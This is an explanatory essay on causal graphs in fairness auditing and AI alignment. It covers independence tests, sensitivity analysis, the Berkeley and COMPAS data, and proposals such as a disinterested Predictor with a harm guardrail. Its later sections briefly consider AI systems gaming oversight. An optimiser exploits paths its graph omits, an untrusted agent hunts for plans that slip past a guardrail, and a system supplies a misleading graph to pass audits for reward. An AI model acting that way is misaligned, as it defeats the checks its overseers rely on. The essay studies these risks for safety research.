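### Why passing proves little

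Eulig and colleagues describe a graph that passes the test as "corroborated (but not verified)". Graphs in the same equivalence class all pass or all fail, so the test cannot distinguish a graph in which smoking causes tar and tar causes cancer from one in which cancer causes tar and tar causes smoking. It also cannot determine whether race influences where people live or whether the two only share a hidden cause.

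A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so no independence test can reject it. A modeller can therefore always make a failing graph pass by adding enough arrows. Adding arrows is often the right response, but it leaves fewer independences to test against the data, so passing after several such repairs is weak evidence for the arrows that remain.

### The Berkeley admissions test

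An auditor can also test a single arrow while allowing for a hidden confounder. For the Berkeley admissions data, the usual fairness hypothesis is that sex affects admission only through choice of department. The admissions gap between men and women vanished within departments, which fits this hypothesis if there are no hidden confounders.

The statistician William Kruskal objected that a factor such as an applicant's state of residence might influence both the choice of department and the admission decision. Department would then be a collider, and comparing men and women within a department could create a difference or hide one. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues therefore allow for any hidden confounder of department and admission in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), and ask whether the data could still contradict the hypothesis.

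Suppose sex has no direct influence on admission. Department 1 would then admit some share of all potential applicants and reject the rest, and those shares would be the same for men and women. The men who apply there and get in can't be a larger share of all men than the share it would admit. The women who apply there and don't get in can't be a larger share of all women than the share it would reject. The two limits add up to 1, so

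P(applies to department 1 and gets in, given male) + P(applies to department 1 and doesn't get in, given female) ≤ 1

The same must hold with the sexes swapped, and for every other department. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of frequencies that were plausible given the data from the six largest departments, and none broke the rule. They call the case "undecidable" rather than fair, because the data fit some models with direct discrimination and some without it.

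This test is extremely weak. In the hypothetical university from the section on fairness, 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women apply to department 1, and everyone else applies to department 2. Suppose the university admits every man and rejects every woman. The sum for admitted men and rejected women is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 in department 1 and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 in department 2, so the university passes. These results could occur without discrimination if every man happened to choose the department that would admit him and every woman the one that would reject her. That is implausible, but the test can't rule it out because it allows hidden confounders of any strength.

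The Berkeley data could not have failed the test either. Bhadane and colleagues' estimates imply that every sum was below 0.4. The two sums for a department add up to the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did, so those shares totaled less than 0.8. With those application shares, no pattern of admissions could have pushed a sum above 1.

The researchers also examined 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.57 per cent of men and 3.68 per cent of women graduated with distinction, a gap that remained within academic fields. The awards were unfair if there were no hidden confounders, but their fairness is again undecidable if hidden confounders are allowed. To get a more useful answer, an auditor has to assume a limit on how strong the hidden confounder can be.

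### Letting in a hidden confounder by degrees

*Sensitivity analysis* means computing how much a conclusion changes when an untestable assumption is relaxed by a stated amount. It goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a hidden confounder of a certain strength, recalculates the result, and repeats this with stronger confounders until the conclusion no longer holds. Experts then judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

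Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply this to counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues defined it. They return to the law-school data, predicting first-year grades from college grades, G, and an entrance test, L. In the guessed graph, race influences G and L, G influences L, and the noise terms of G and L are independent. The rival graph has the same arrows, but the noise terms have a correlation p, as they might if family income influenced both. The procedure has five steps:

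1. Fit the guessed graph's equations and calculate each student's noise terms.
2. Train a predictor that uses only those noise terms. If the guessed graph is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Fit the rival graph's equations, with the correlation fixed at p.
4. Use the rival equations to calculate what each student's G and L would have been had their race been different.
5. Put these values through the guessed equations and the predictor. Square the change in each student's prediction and take the average.

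The auditor repeats steps 3 to 5 for different values of p. With three or more variables, a program searches for the correlations that produce the most unfairness, with a limit on the size of each correlation.

A small example shows when a hidden confounder matters. Let A be 0 or 1 for two equally common racial groups, and suppose the true equations are

G = −A + u

L = G + v

where u and v have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Changing A from 1 to 0 raises both G and L by 1. Two modellers both assume that u and v are independent, but only one draws an arrow from race to L.

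| Arrow from race to L? | Fitted equation for L | Predicted rise in L | True rise in L | Squared change in the noise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5G + 0.5A | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No | 1.4G + a constant | 1.4 | 1 | 0.16 |

The first modeller gets both coefficients wrong, but the errors cancel, so the noise term stays the same when race changes and a predictor that uses it is still fair. The extra arrow in the first modeller's graph isn't in the true equations, but it prevents the confounder from making this predictor unfair. The second modeller's noise term falls by 0.4 when race changes, so a predictor that uses it is unfair. The second modeller would have caught the problem with an independence test, because the graph implies that race and L are unrelated among students with the same G, and in the data they are related.

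On the law-school data, unfairness rose as soon as p moved away from 0, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. It was lower for negative correlations. Kilbertus and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

These results are weaker evidence about hidden confounding than they seem. Both graphs include every possible arrow from race to the other inputs and among those inputs, and the hidden confounders don't influence race. With normally distributed noise, enough data and equations that fit well, the errors should cancel as they did for the first modeller, whatever the correlation. Some of the measured unfairness therefore probably comes from imperfectly fitted equations. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that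 a slight misfit caused the initial rise on the law-school data and that numerical instability caused the last one.

They also report that the predictor remained fairer, at every correlation, than two ordinary predictors, one that used every variable and one that used everything except race. But they measured the two kinds of predictor differently:

- For the fair predictor, unfairness is the average squared change in its predictions when race changes.
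- For the ordinary predictors, it is the average squared difference between their predictions and the fair predictor's, for the same students with their actual race.

The second measure counts any disagreement with the fair predictor as unfairness. A predictor that gave every student one point more than the fair predictor does would score 1, even though race would affect its grades no more than it affects the fair predictor's. The ordinary predictors may well be less fair, but an auditor would need to test them with the same change of race to find out.

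### Confounders that involve race, and data that record the wrong thing

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden confounders between the protected attribute and the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. In its example, a model predicts prison sentences from the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The data lack family background and birthplace, which may be related to both race and the sentence.

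The auditor chooses a number, Γ, that limits how strong the hidden confounding is assumed to be. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. When Γ is 2, among people with the same recorded confounders who are split equally between two racial groups, a given family background can be at most a third more or a third less common in one group than overall. The method turns this limit into upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and confounded parts of a disparity. It can also train a predictor to keep the worst case small.

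Unlike Kilbertus and colleagues' method, it doesn't require each equation to be a function of the parents plus separate noise. It still takes the other arrows as given, and someone has to choose Γ.

Even a graph with the right arrows can mislead if the data don't measure what its nodes are supposed to represent. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examine three such problems:

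- *Proxy labels.* A company wants to predict how good an employee will be, but trains its model on performance reviews, which may be biased.
- *Selection.* A bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them.
- *Other policies.* The bank also sets interest rates, which affect whether people repay.

They found at least one of these problems in each of 14 standard fairness datasets, and all three in about 60 per cent of them. They drew a causal graph for each problem and calculated how wrong a fairness measure could be, given the problem's size. Most of the measures they tested compare rates between groups and don't involve counterfactuals.

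Small problems were often enough to make a measure uninformative. One predictor was trained on the Adult census data to have equal error rates across groups. When the researchers allowed up to 5 per cent of the labels to be wrong and 5 per cent of the population to be missing, the gap in its error rates could, in the worst case, be as large as is mathematically possible. This is less surprising if all the errors can fall in one group. In a dataset of 1,000 people, 5 per cent is 50 wrong labels, which could be half the labels in a minority group of 100.

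Comparing how often each group receives a favourable decision was the most robust approach, because it doesn't use the outcome. Checking whether a prediction means the same thing for every group was the most fragile.

These are worst cases, and an auditor can narrow the range by adding assumptions. But the result can then depend mostly on those assumptions. Fawkes and colleagues analysed COMPAS, a dataset of American court records that uses recorded reoffences as a proxy for actual ones. When they deleted the arrow from a defendant's other characteristics to the recording error, the range for one error rate shrank to a single value. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that the auditor can see which ones produce the result.

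### Satisfying several graphs at once

A developer who can't rule out a rival graph can try to make a predictor fair under both graphs. In 2017, Russell and colleagues proposed training a predictor with a penalty for unfairness under several hand-drawn causal models at once, as Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. The method aims for approximate fairness under each model.

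Requiring exact fairness under every model can discard a lot of information. In the earlier example, race may or may not influence the neighbourhood index X2. If it does, changing A from 0 to 1 raises X2 by 1.

| What the predictor uses | Change if race doesn't influence X2 | Change if it does |
|---|---|---|
| X2 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 − A | −1 | 0 |
| X2 − A/2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Only the last option is fair under both graphs, so a linear predictor has to ignore the neighbourhood. If the developer tolerates a change of 0.1 in either direction under each graph, the predictor can give X2 a weight of up to 0.2. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how useful the disputed variables are and how much unfairness the developer will accept. The method still assumes that one of the candidate models is close to the truth, so it doesn't protect against a confounder that both graphs omit.

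### Using what the whole equivalence class agrees on

A developer can learn an equivalence class of graphs from data instead of drawing candidates by hand, then predict using only the variables that don't descend from the protected attribute in any of those graphs. Valério and colleagues credit Zuo and colleagues (2022) with an algorithm that selects such variables and a proof that the resulting predictions are counterfactually fair. The proof holds whichever graph in the class is right.

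This can leave little to predict with. Suppose the data establish only the links

race — postcode — income

and no directions. Three graphs fit. Race influences neither of the other variables in two of them, but in the third it influences both, so the developer must discard both. Adding the rule that nothing influences race removes the two harmless graphs and doesn't bring either variable back.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the counterfactual predictions across the class of graphs and use them to guard against the worst case. Their algorithm avoids listing every graph. But the true graph has to be in the class, and a discovery algorithm can leave it out if an independence test gives the wrong result.

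### Grouping variables into clusters

Errors in independence tests become more likely as the number of variables grows. With 45 variables there are 990 pairs to consider, but if the developer sorts the variables into 15 groups of three, there are only 105 pairs of groups. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) learns an equivalence class over such groups without needing to know the arrows inside each group. The method then lists the sets of groups that might need adjusting for and trains the predictor to reduce the worst unfairness across those sets.

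The goal is *interventional fairness*, which requires the overall distribution of predictions to stay the same when an intervention changes the protected attribute. This is weaker than counterfactual fairness, which applies to each individual.

Chikahara compared the method with two others that use an equivalence class over individual variables. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then unfairness. Accuracy is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

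| | Adult (income) | German credit | OULAD (student records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature, no fairness penalty | 0.874 / 0.030 | 0.762 / 0.173 | 0.697 / 0.061 |
| Equivalence class, first method | 0.812 / 0.015 | 0.756 / 0.082 | 0.641 / 0.005 |
| Equivalence class, second method | 0.764 / 0.015 | 0.750 / 0.151 | 0.639 / 0.003 |
| Clusters | 0.829 / 0.014 | 0.760 / 0.065 | 0.660 / 0.001 |
| Only non-descendants in a supplied graph | 0.709 / 0 | 0.582 / 0 | 0.628 / 0 |

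The cluster method lost between 0.002 and 0.045 in accuracy, less than either rival on all three datasets. Its advantage in fairness on Adult is much smaller than the variation between runs. Nobody knows the true graphs for these datasets, so Chikahara measured every method's unfairness using graphs from earlier research. The cluster method is meant for people without a reliable graph, yet its unfairness scores depend on graphs that may be wrong. Zanna and colleagues' three algorithms, for example, produced different graphs for Adult.

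Simulated data avoid this problem. In linear systems with 45 variables, unfairness averaged 0.020 for the cluster method and 0.040 and 0.052 for the other two, though it varied widely between systems.

The method assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the groups of variables don't form a loop. Groups can form a loop even when the individual variables don't. Suppose one group contains occupation and working hours, and another contains marital status and number of children. If marriage affects working hours and occupation affects how many children people have, each group influences the other. In Chikahara's tests, the learned graphs could still help reduce unfairness when groups formed loops, but this isn't guaranteed.

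### Reporting the range of verdicts

An auditor who only has to judge an existing model can report how the model's fairness varies across plausible graphs. Valério and colleagues resample the data many times and run a discovery algorithm on each sample, subject to rules such as "nothing influences race". They list every graph in each equivalence class and fit linear equations to each graph. Then they change each person's protected attribute under each graph and count how often the model's decision flips. The audit doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because it doesn't change the model.

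On COMPAS, the researchers trained three models, without race as an input, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The discovery algorithm had to place race, age and sex before all other variables in the graph. The table shows the results of changing race to African-American for white defendants whom the models had predicted would not reoffend.

| Model | Predictions that flipped to "will reoffend" | 95% interval across graphs |
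|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 41.7–42.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.8–28.8% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 24.5–29.1% |

The narrow intervals show that the graphs the algorithm found lead to nearly the same verdict. That verdict could still be more than a percentage point from the truth, because every graph relies on the same rules and none includes hidden confounders.

On the Adult data, the audit's verdict depended on the rules given to the algorithm. When the algorithm had no background knowledge, the audit pointed towards no discrimination against women, with a lot of uncertainty. When it had to put age, native country, race and sex first, the audit found discrimination with high confidence. The learned graphs differed more in their individual arrows under this rule, so graphs can lead to the same verdict even when their arrows differ.

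A rule can also lead to a confident conclusion in either direction. In simulated data, Valério and colleagues first required that nothing influence the protected attribute. Under that rule, changing the attribute flipped 58 per cent of a logistic regression's negative predictions (interval 50 to 67 per cent). When they instead forbade one arrow out of the attribute, the share fell to 0.4 per cent (interval 0 to 7 per cent). The data and the model were the same, so at least one of these intervals is far from the truth. An auditor should therefore publish the rules with the interval and show the result under any rule someone might reasonably dispute.

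Kilbertus and colleagues vary the hidden confounding in a graph whose arrows stay fixed, while Valério and colleagues assume there is no hidden confounding and vary the arrows. An auditor could combine the two approaches by running a sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding on each plausible graph. This would widen the range of verdicts. Experts would also have to judge how strong the confounding could plausibly be under each graph, because a variable missing from one graph may already be included in another.

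## Does the alignment problem move into the modeller's assumptions?

A developer can prove that a recommender has no incentive to change its users' opinions, provided that the causal diagram is right. A sceptic could answer that the developer has exchanged one hard problem for another. The argument runs:

1. The guarantee has the form "if this graph is right, the system is safe".
2. The available data do not settle which graph is right.
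3. Some choices in the graph are value judgements.
4. The method cannot detect errors in its own graph, and a strong optimiser may exploit a path that the graph leaves out.

The sceptic concludes that assuming a causal graph moves the hard part of alignment, getting a system to do what people want, into the choice of graph. The sceptic's premises fit some methods better than others.

| | Guarantee depends on the graph | Data leave the graph open | Value judgements | Optimiser can exploit errors |
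|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes, in labelling paths | Yes, in training for accuracy |
| Robustness | Yes | Partly, since examples from the new domain help | Few | Rarely |
| Reward models | In theory, though developers also rely on benchmarks | Yes | Yes, in defining quality | Yes, in training a language model on the score |
| Interpretability | Researchers test the graph, but the test depends on the alignment map | Yes, even with many interventions | Few | Yes, in searching for a map |
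| Incentives | Yes | Partly, since experiments and design choices help | Yes, in choosing delicate variables | Yes |

The argument is weakest for robustness. If a wrong graph makes a predictor fail in a new domain, a developer with some labelled examples from that domain can see the failure, whereas a lender whose causal graph of race is wrong gets no such signal.

An omitted path matters more when the system searches more thoroughly. Suppose one post in 1,000 raises a recommender's score by changing readers' opinions, and no other post scores as high. A system that picks a post at random will show it 0.1 per cent of the time. One that compares 100 random posts and shows the best will show it 10 per cent of the time, and one that compares all 1,000 will always show it. The same arrow is missing from the graph in each case, so a developer who tests only a weak version of the system could easily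 conclude that the omission is harmless.

Even where all four premises hold, the new problem may be easier than the old one. Whether race influences where people live is a narrower question than whether a lending model is fair, and there is historical evidence about it. But drawing influences as arrows doesn't make it easier to decide which ones are acceptable. How much of the difficulty returns depends on how well the replies work.

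### Assumptions nobody drew

One reply is that methods without a graph rely on causal assumptions too. A modeller who chooses invariant risk minimization, for example, assumes one family of graphs over another. Causal Incentives, a group of researchers who use causal models to study AI agents, describes a similar case in reinforcement learning. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, rely on different causal assumptions about their environment, and these determine how a user's interventions affect what the agent learns. A developer could choose between them without noticing that they were making a causal assumption.

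A published graph at least gives critics something to dispute. Readers can see that two research teams disagree about race and postcode because both teams drew their graphs. Without the graphs, the teams would still have made assumptions, but these would have been harder to see. Missing arrows are still easy to overlook, so drawing a graph helps only if someone checks it.

### What the designer controls

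Everitt and colleagues reply that causal relationships often follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. This is true of some arrows. The developer of a recommender decides what the system sees and what goes into its reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the chosen posts and on records made before the system acts, and the system can't tamper with the calculation. A user's later opinions then can't affect the reward, so the developer can leave out that arrow without knowing any psychology.

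The reply fails when the reward depends on what happens afterwards. If the developer rewards real clicks, or clicks predicted from past users' behaviour, the relevant arrows depend on how people react to posts. The university in Everitt and colleagues' example has the same difficulty. It decides whether its grade predictor sees an applicant's school, but not whether race influences which school the applicant attended.

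Everitt and colleagues also warn that relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams. People's habits change, partly in response to the systems they use, so a diagram that was right at launch may be wrong a year later. A developer can often gain certainty by making the reward depend on less of the world, but this may make the system less useful.

### Reading a graph from a capable agent

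Perhaps a capable AI system has already learned the graph that the modeller needs. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They acknowledge that safety and fairness methods need causal models that are hard to learn, and suggest that developers could extract these models from such agents.

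The survey of exercise and health shows how extraction works. Three models fit the survey. The first, in which exercise affects health, implies that 80 per cent of people would be healthy if everyone exercised. The other two imply 50 per cent. Suppose an agent knows what the experimenters have changed and always makes the best guess about whether a randomly chosen person is healthy.

1. The experimenters make everyone exercise. If the first model is right, the agent guesses "healthy". This shows only that the chance of good health is at least a half.
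2. They also force poor health on a random share r of people. The chance of good health is now 0.8(1 − r).
3. They raise r until the agent changes its guess. This happens when 0.8(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.375.
4. An observer who sees the change can work backwards. The original chance was 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.
5. The experimenters stop everyone from exercising and repeat the procedure, this time forcing good health on some people. The observer finds a chance of 0.2. Since 0.8 and 0.2 differ, exercise must influence health.

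Under either of the other two models, the chance in step 1 would be 0.5, and the agent would guess "unhealthy" whenever r was above zero.

The theorem extends this to every variable that influences the agent's utility. The agent must cope with all *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding 3 to it. It must also cope with random mixtures of them, like the one in step 2. If the agent always chooses optimally, its choices reveal the graph and all its probabilities, except in a few finely balanced environments. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows.

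The proof covers only decisions that don't change the parts of the environment that affect the agent's utility. It therefore applies to classifying an image but not to most work in robotics. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that claims the same result "even under mediation" in its title.

### Why the agent's model may not help

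In Richens and Everitt's worked example, the observer must already know the list of variables, the agent's utility function and the agent's choice after every intervention. If nobody lists users' opinions as a variable, the procedure will return a graph without them.

The agent does not have to represent the world in the modeller's variables either. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model, but not how the agent stores it. An agent that works with images might store mixtures of height and brightness and still make the same choices as one that stores them separately. A researcher would then need an alignment map to find "height" inside the network.

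The procedure also recovers the model implied by the agent's choices, which is correct only if those choices are right. An agent that wrongly treated health as the cause of exercise would change its guess at once, and the observer would recover the agent's mistaken model. To rule this out, a developer has to check the agent in the changed environments by running many of the experiments that would have revealed the graph anyway.

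Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, and so can't become robust in the sense of the theorem. An agent trained only on the exercise survey would be in the same position as the health ministry.

Finally, the recovered model gives the effects of interventions, but counterfactual fairness also requires an equation for each variable, and no causal model shows which paths are acceptable. The theorem is therefore most useful for systems that engineers can test under many different settings, such as a fusion plasma controller, and much less useful for a lender, who can't intervene on race.

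### What behaviour in one environment reveals

Developers more often see an AI system in its training environment and have to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much developers can infer from the system's behaviour in training. They assume that the AI chooses whatever works best according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each choice in training. As reasons to expect an AI to have such a model, they cite the robust-agents theorem and two related results, one about rational preferences and one about agents that can achieve many simple goals.

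In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It has learned exactly how well each works for its training patients. The developer then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the training patients had. At least two internal models fit everything the developer has seen:

| | Success with A | Success with B | AI's choice |
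|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The data do limit what the AI's model could predict. In training, 40 per cent of all patients had the relevant blood pressure and succeeded with B, while 20 per cent had it and succeeded with A. The other 60 per cent of patients had a different blood pressure, so nobody saw how they would respond at the relevant one. B's success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent, and A's anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. B could be up to 80 percentage points better than A or up to 40 points worse, so the developer can't rule out either choice.

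If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, behaviour in training rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also considered an older population in which the developer knows that 90 per cent of patients have high blood pressure. Even knowing this didn't rule out either treatment.

The result for fairness is worse. Suppose 60 per cent of one group succeed after a certain decision. The AI's behaviour is then consistent with a model in which changing their group would lower that rate by 60 points, raise it by 40, or change it by any amount in between. The range always includes zero, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI's model treats a decision as counterfactually unfair. It also can't show that the model treats the decision as close to fair.

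Bellot and colleagues can narrow the range for the medical AI by assuming part of a causal diagram. For example, they can assume that a recorded variable accounts for any confounding between blood pressure and the outcome. So a developer who wants to learn about an AI's causal model from its behaviour in one environment may first have to supply causal assumptions.

### Who chooses the variables?

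Hobbhahn and Seiler ask in *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment* where causal information comes from if people need causal assumptions to get it, and how anyone gets variables out of raw sense data. One commenter thought programs could find variables by looking for patterns. For instance, pixels that change together probably share a cause, such as an object in the scene. Another participant replied that knowing there is a shared cause doesn't tell you what the graph looks like.

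In a separate online discussion, a reader objected that something has to decide how to divide the world into variables, and that an AI might divide it differently from people. A researcher who works on causal models of agents agreed that the variables form a frame of reference, but argued that causation is objective once people have settled how to measure and set each variable, because anyone who runs the same experiment will get the same distribution of results.

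The reader answered with an example in which a sensor controls the sprinklers for a lawn that needs water only when a violet cube is on it. The owner puts down a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to the owner but not to the sensor, and the grass dies. The researcher replied that the owner and the sensor were measuring different variables. Careful testing usually prevents this in practice, though it might not with a superintelligent system. The researcher added that all language has this problem, so causal models are no worse than other ways of describing AI systems.

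That is a fair defence of causal models against the alternatives, but it doesn't justify a guarantee. A proof about violet cubes protects the lawn only if the sensor classifies the same objects as violet that the owner would. A system rewarded for the sensor's readings could also gain by finding objects that fool it, and a stronger system would find more of them.

### Weighing many causal models

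Another commenter on Hobbhahn and Seiler's post suggested keeping many causal models and giving more weight to those that predict best, while accepting that someone must still choose the relevant factors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose something similar on a much larger scale. Their *Predictor* would estimate how likely statements in ordinary language are to be true, without having goals of its own. The design has four parts:

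1. Label the data. A program marks each record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a claim that someone made. The claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would enter the data only as something the Flat Earth Society said.
2. Weigh the models. A *prior* gives some probability to every model in a very broad class, with exponentially more for models that have shorter descriptions. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the models that explain the data best.
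3. Train the Predictor. A neural network learns to approximate the resulting probabilities. Training never rewards it for what happens when people use its predictions.
4. Check each answer. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, H. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The modeller no longer has to supply a single correct graph, as long as the class contains a correct model. The guardrail can also account for differences between the models' predictions. If an action would be disastrous under a model with a third of the weight, the estimated risk is at least a third, even if the action is harmless under every other model.

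However, the prior still matters when models fit the data equally well. The three models of exercise and health all fit the survey equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, however many people take part. With equal weights, the predicted share of healthy people if everyone exercised is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.6. Suppose instead that a model's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, and that the model with a hidden cause needs ten more bits than each of the others. Its weight then falls almost to zero, and the prediction becomes 0.65.

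The Predictor's data would include experiments as well as surveys, which would settle many questions about causal structure. Bengio and colleagues accept that some models will remain indistinguishable, such as one in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds and one in which mass in pounds determines mass in kilograms. That ambiguity is harmless, but a similar ambiguity about race and postcode could change whether a decision is judged fair.

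### What the Predictor's designers still choose

The designers choose the prior, the data, the rules for what counts as a fact, the definition of H and the level of risk they will accept. Bengio and colleagues write that defining H well enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". But they argue that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and nobody trains the Predictor to pursue or avoid H.

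This is reasonable for a system that only answers questions. But the proposal also allows for combining the guardrail with an untrusted AI agent. If the agent keeps proposing plans until one passes, it is in effect searching for harms that the definition of H leaves out. The analysis does not cover the safety of such agents.

Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

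probability ≤ C × R

Training starts from a random network. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among random networks with similar training error, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small enough that their product is tiny, but acknowledge that no one can calculate either directly in practice.

The argument that R should be small uses the example of a hypothetical Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and independence seems unlikely when errors have a common source. A Predictor that missed the effect of flattery on users' health could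 make all 10,000 errors for that reason.

If that mistake came from the prior or the data, it wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem. The theorem measures danger by the ideal probabilities that the Predictor is meant to match, and these would contain the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether those probabilities reflect the relevant hazards.

### When one AI supplies the graph for judging another

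If an auditor uses an AI system's causal model to judge AI systems, who checks that causal model? Versions of this problem arise with language models that draw graphs, agents that reveal their causal models and the proposed Predictor.

A second AI helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two language models each missed 40 per cent of the true links, as in Kitson and Constantinou's tests, and their mistakes were independent, they would both miss about 16 per cent of the links. If they made the same mistakes, the figure would still be 40 per cent. Groups of human experts also share mistakes, but an auditor can at least look for experts from different fields.

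A system might also gain from supplying a misleading graph. Suppose its developers reward it whenever it passes an audit, and the auditor uses a graph that the system drew. There is then a path that the incentive test would flag:

graph supplied → auditor's verdict → reward

Bengio and colleagues try to remove such paths by keeping the consequences of predictions out of training. The appeal to design choices is strongest here, since developers largely control what goes into their own training process. But they also have to control how they select systems, because a company that trained several Predictors and kept the one whose answers passed the most audits would restore the path. Bengio and colleagues therefore also forbid choosing between versions by their effects after release.

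Removing the incentive to mislead doesn't ensure that the graph contains everything the system has learned. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem, because a network may hold information that it can't express in statements.

The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on the supplied graph. An auditor can ask the AI to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, then run them. A graph that predicts the results well deserves some trust even if the auditor doesn't understand how the AI produced it. But no experiment can show what one applicant's life would have been like if they had been of another race, or which effects of race a lender may use. An auditor who accepts an AI's answers to those questions still relies on an assumption or a value judgement, and should be able to defend it without appealing to the AI's authority.
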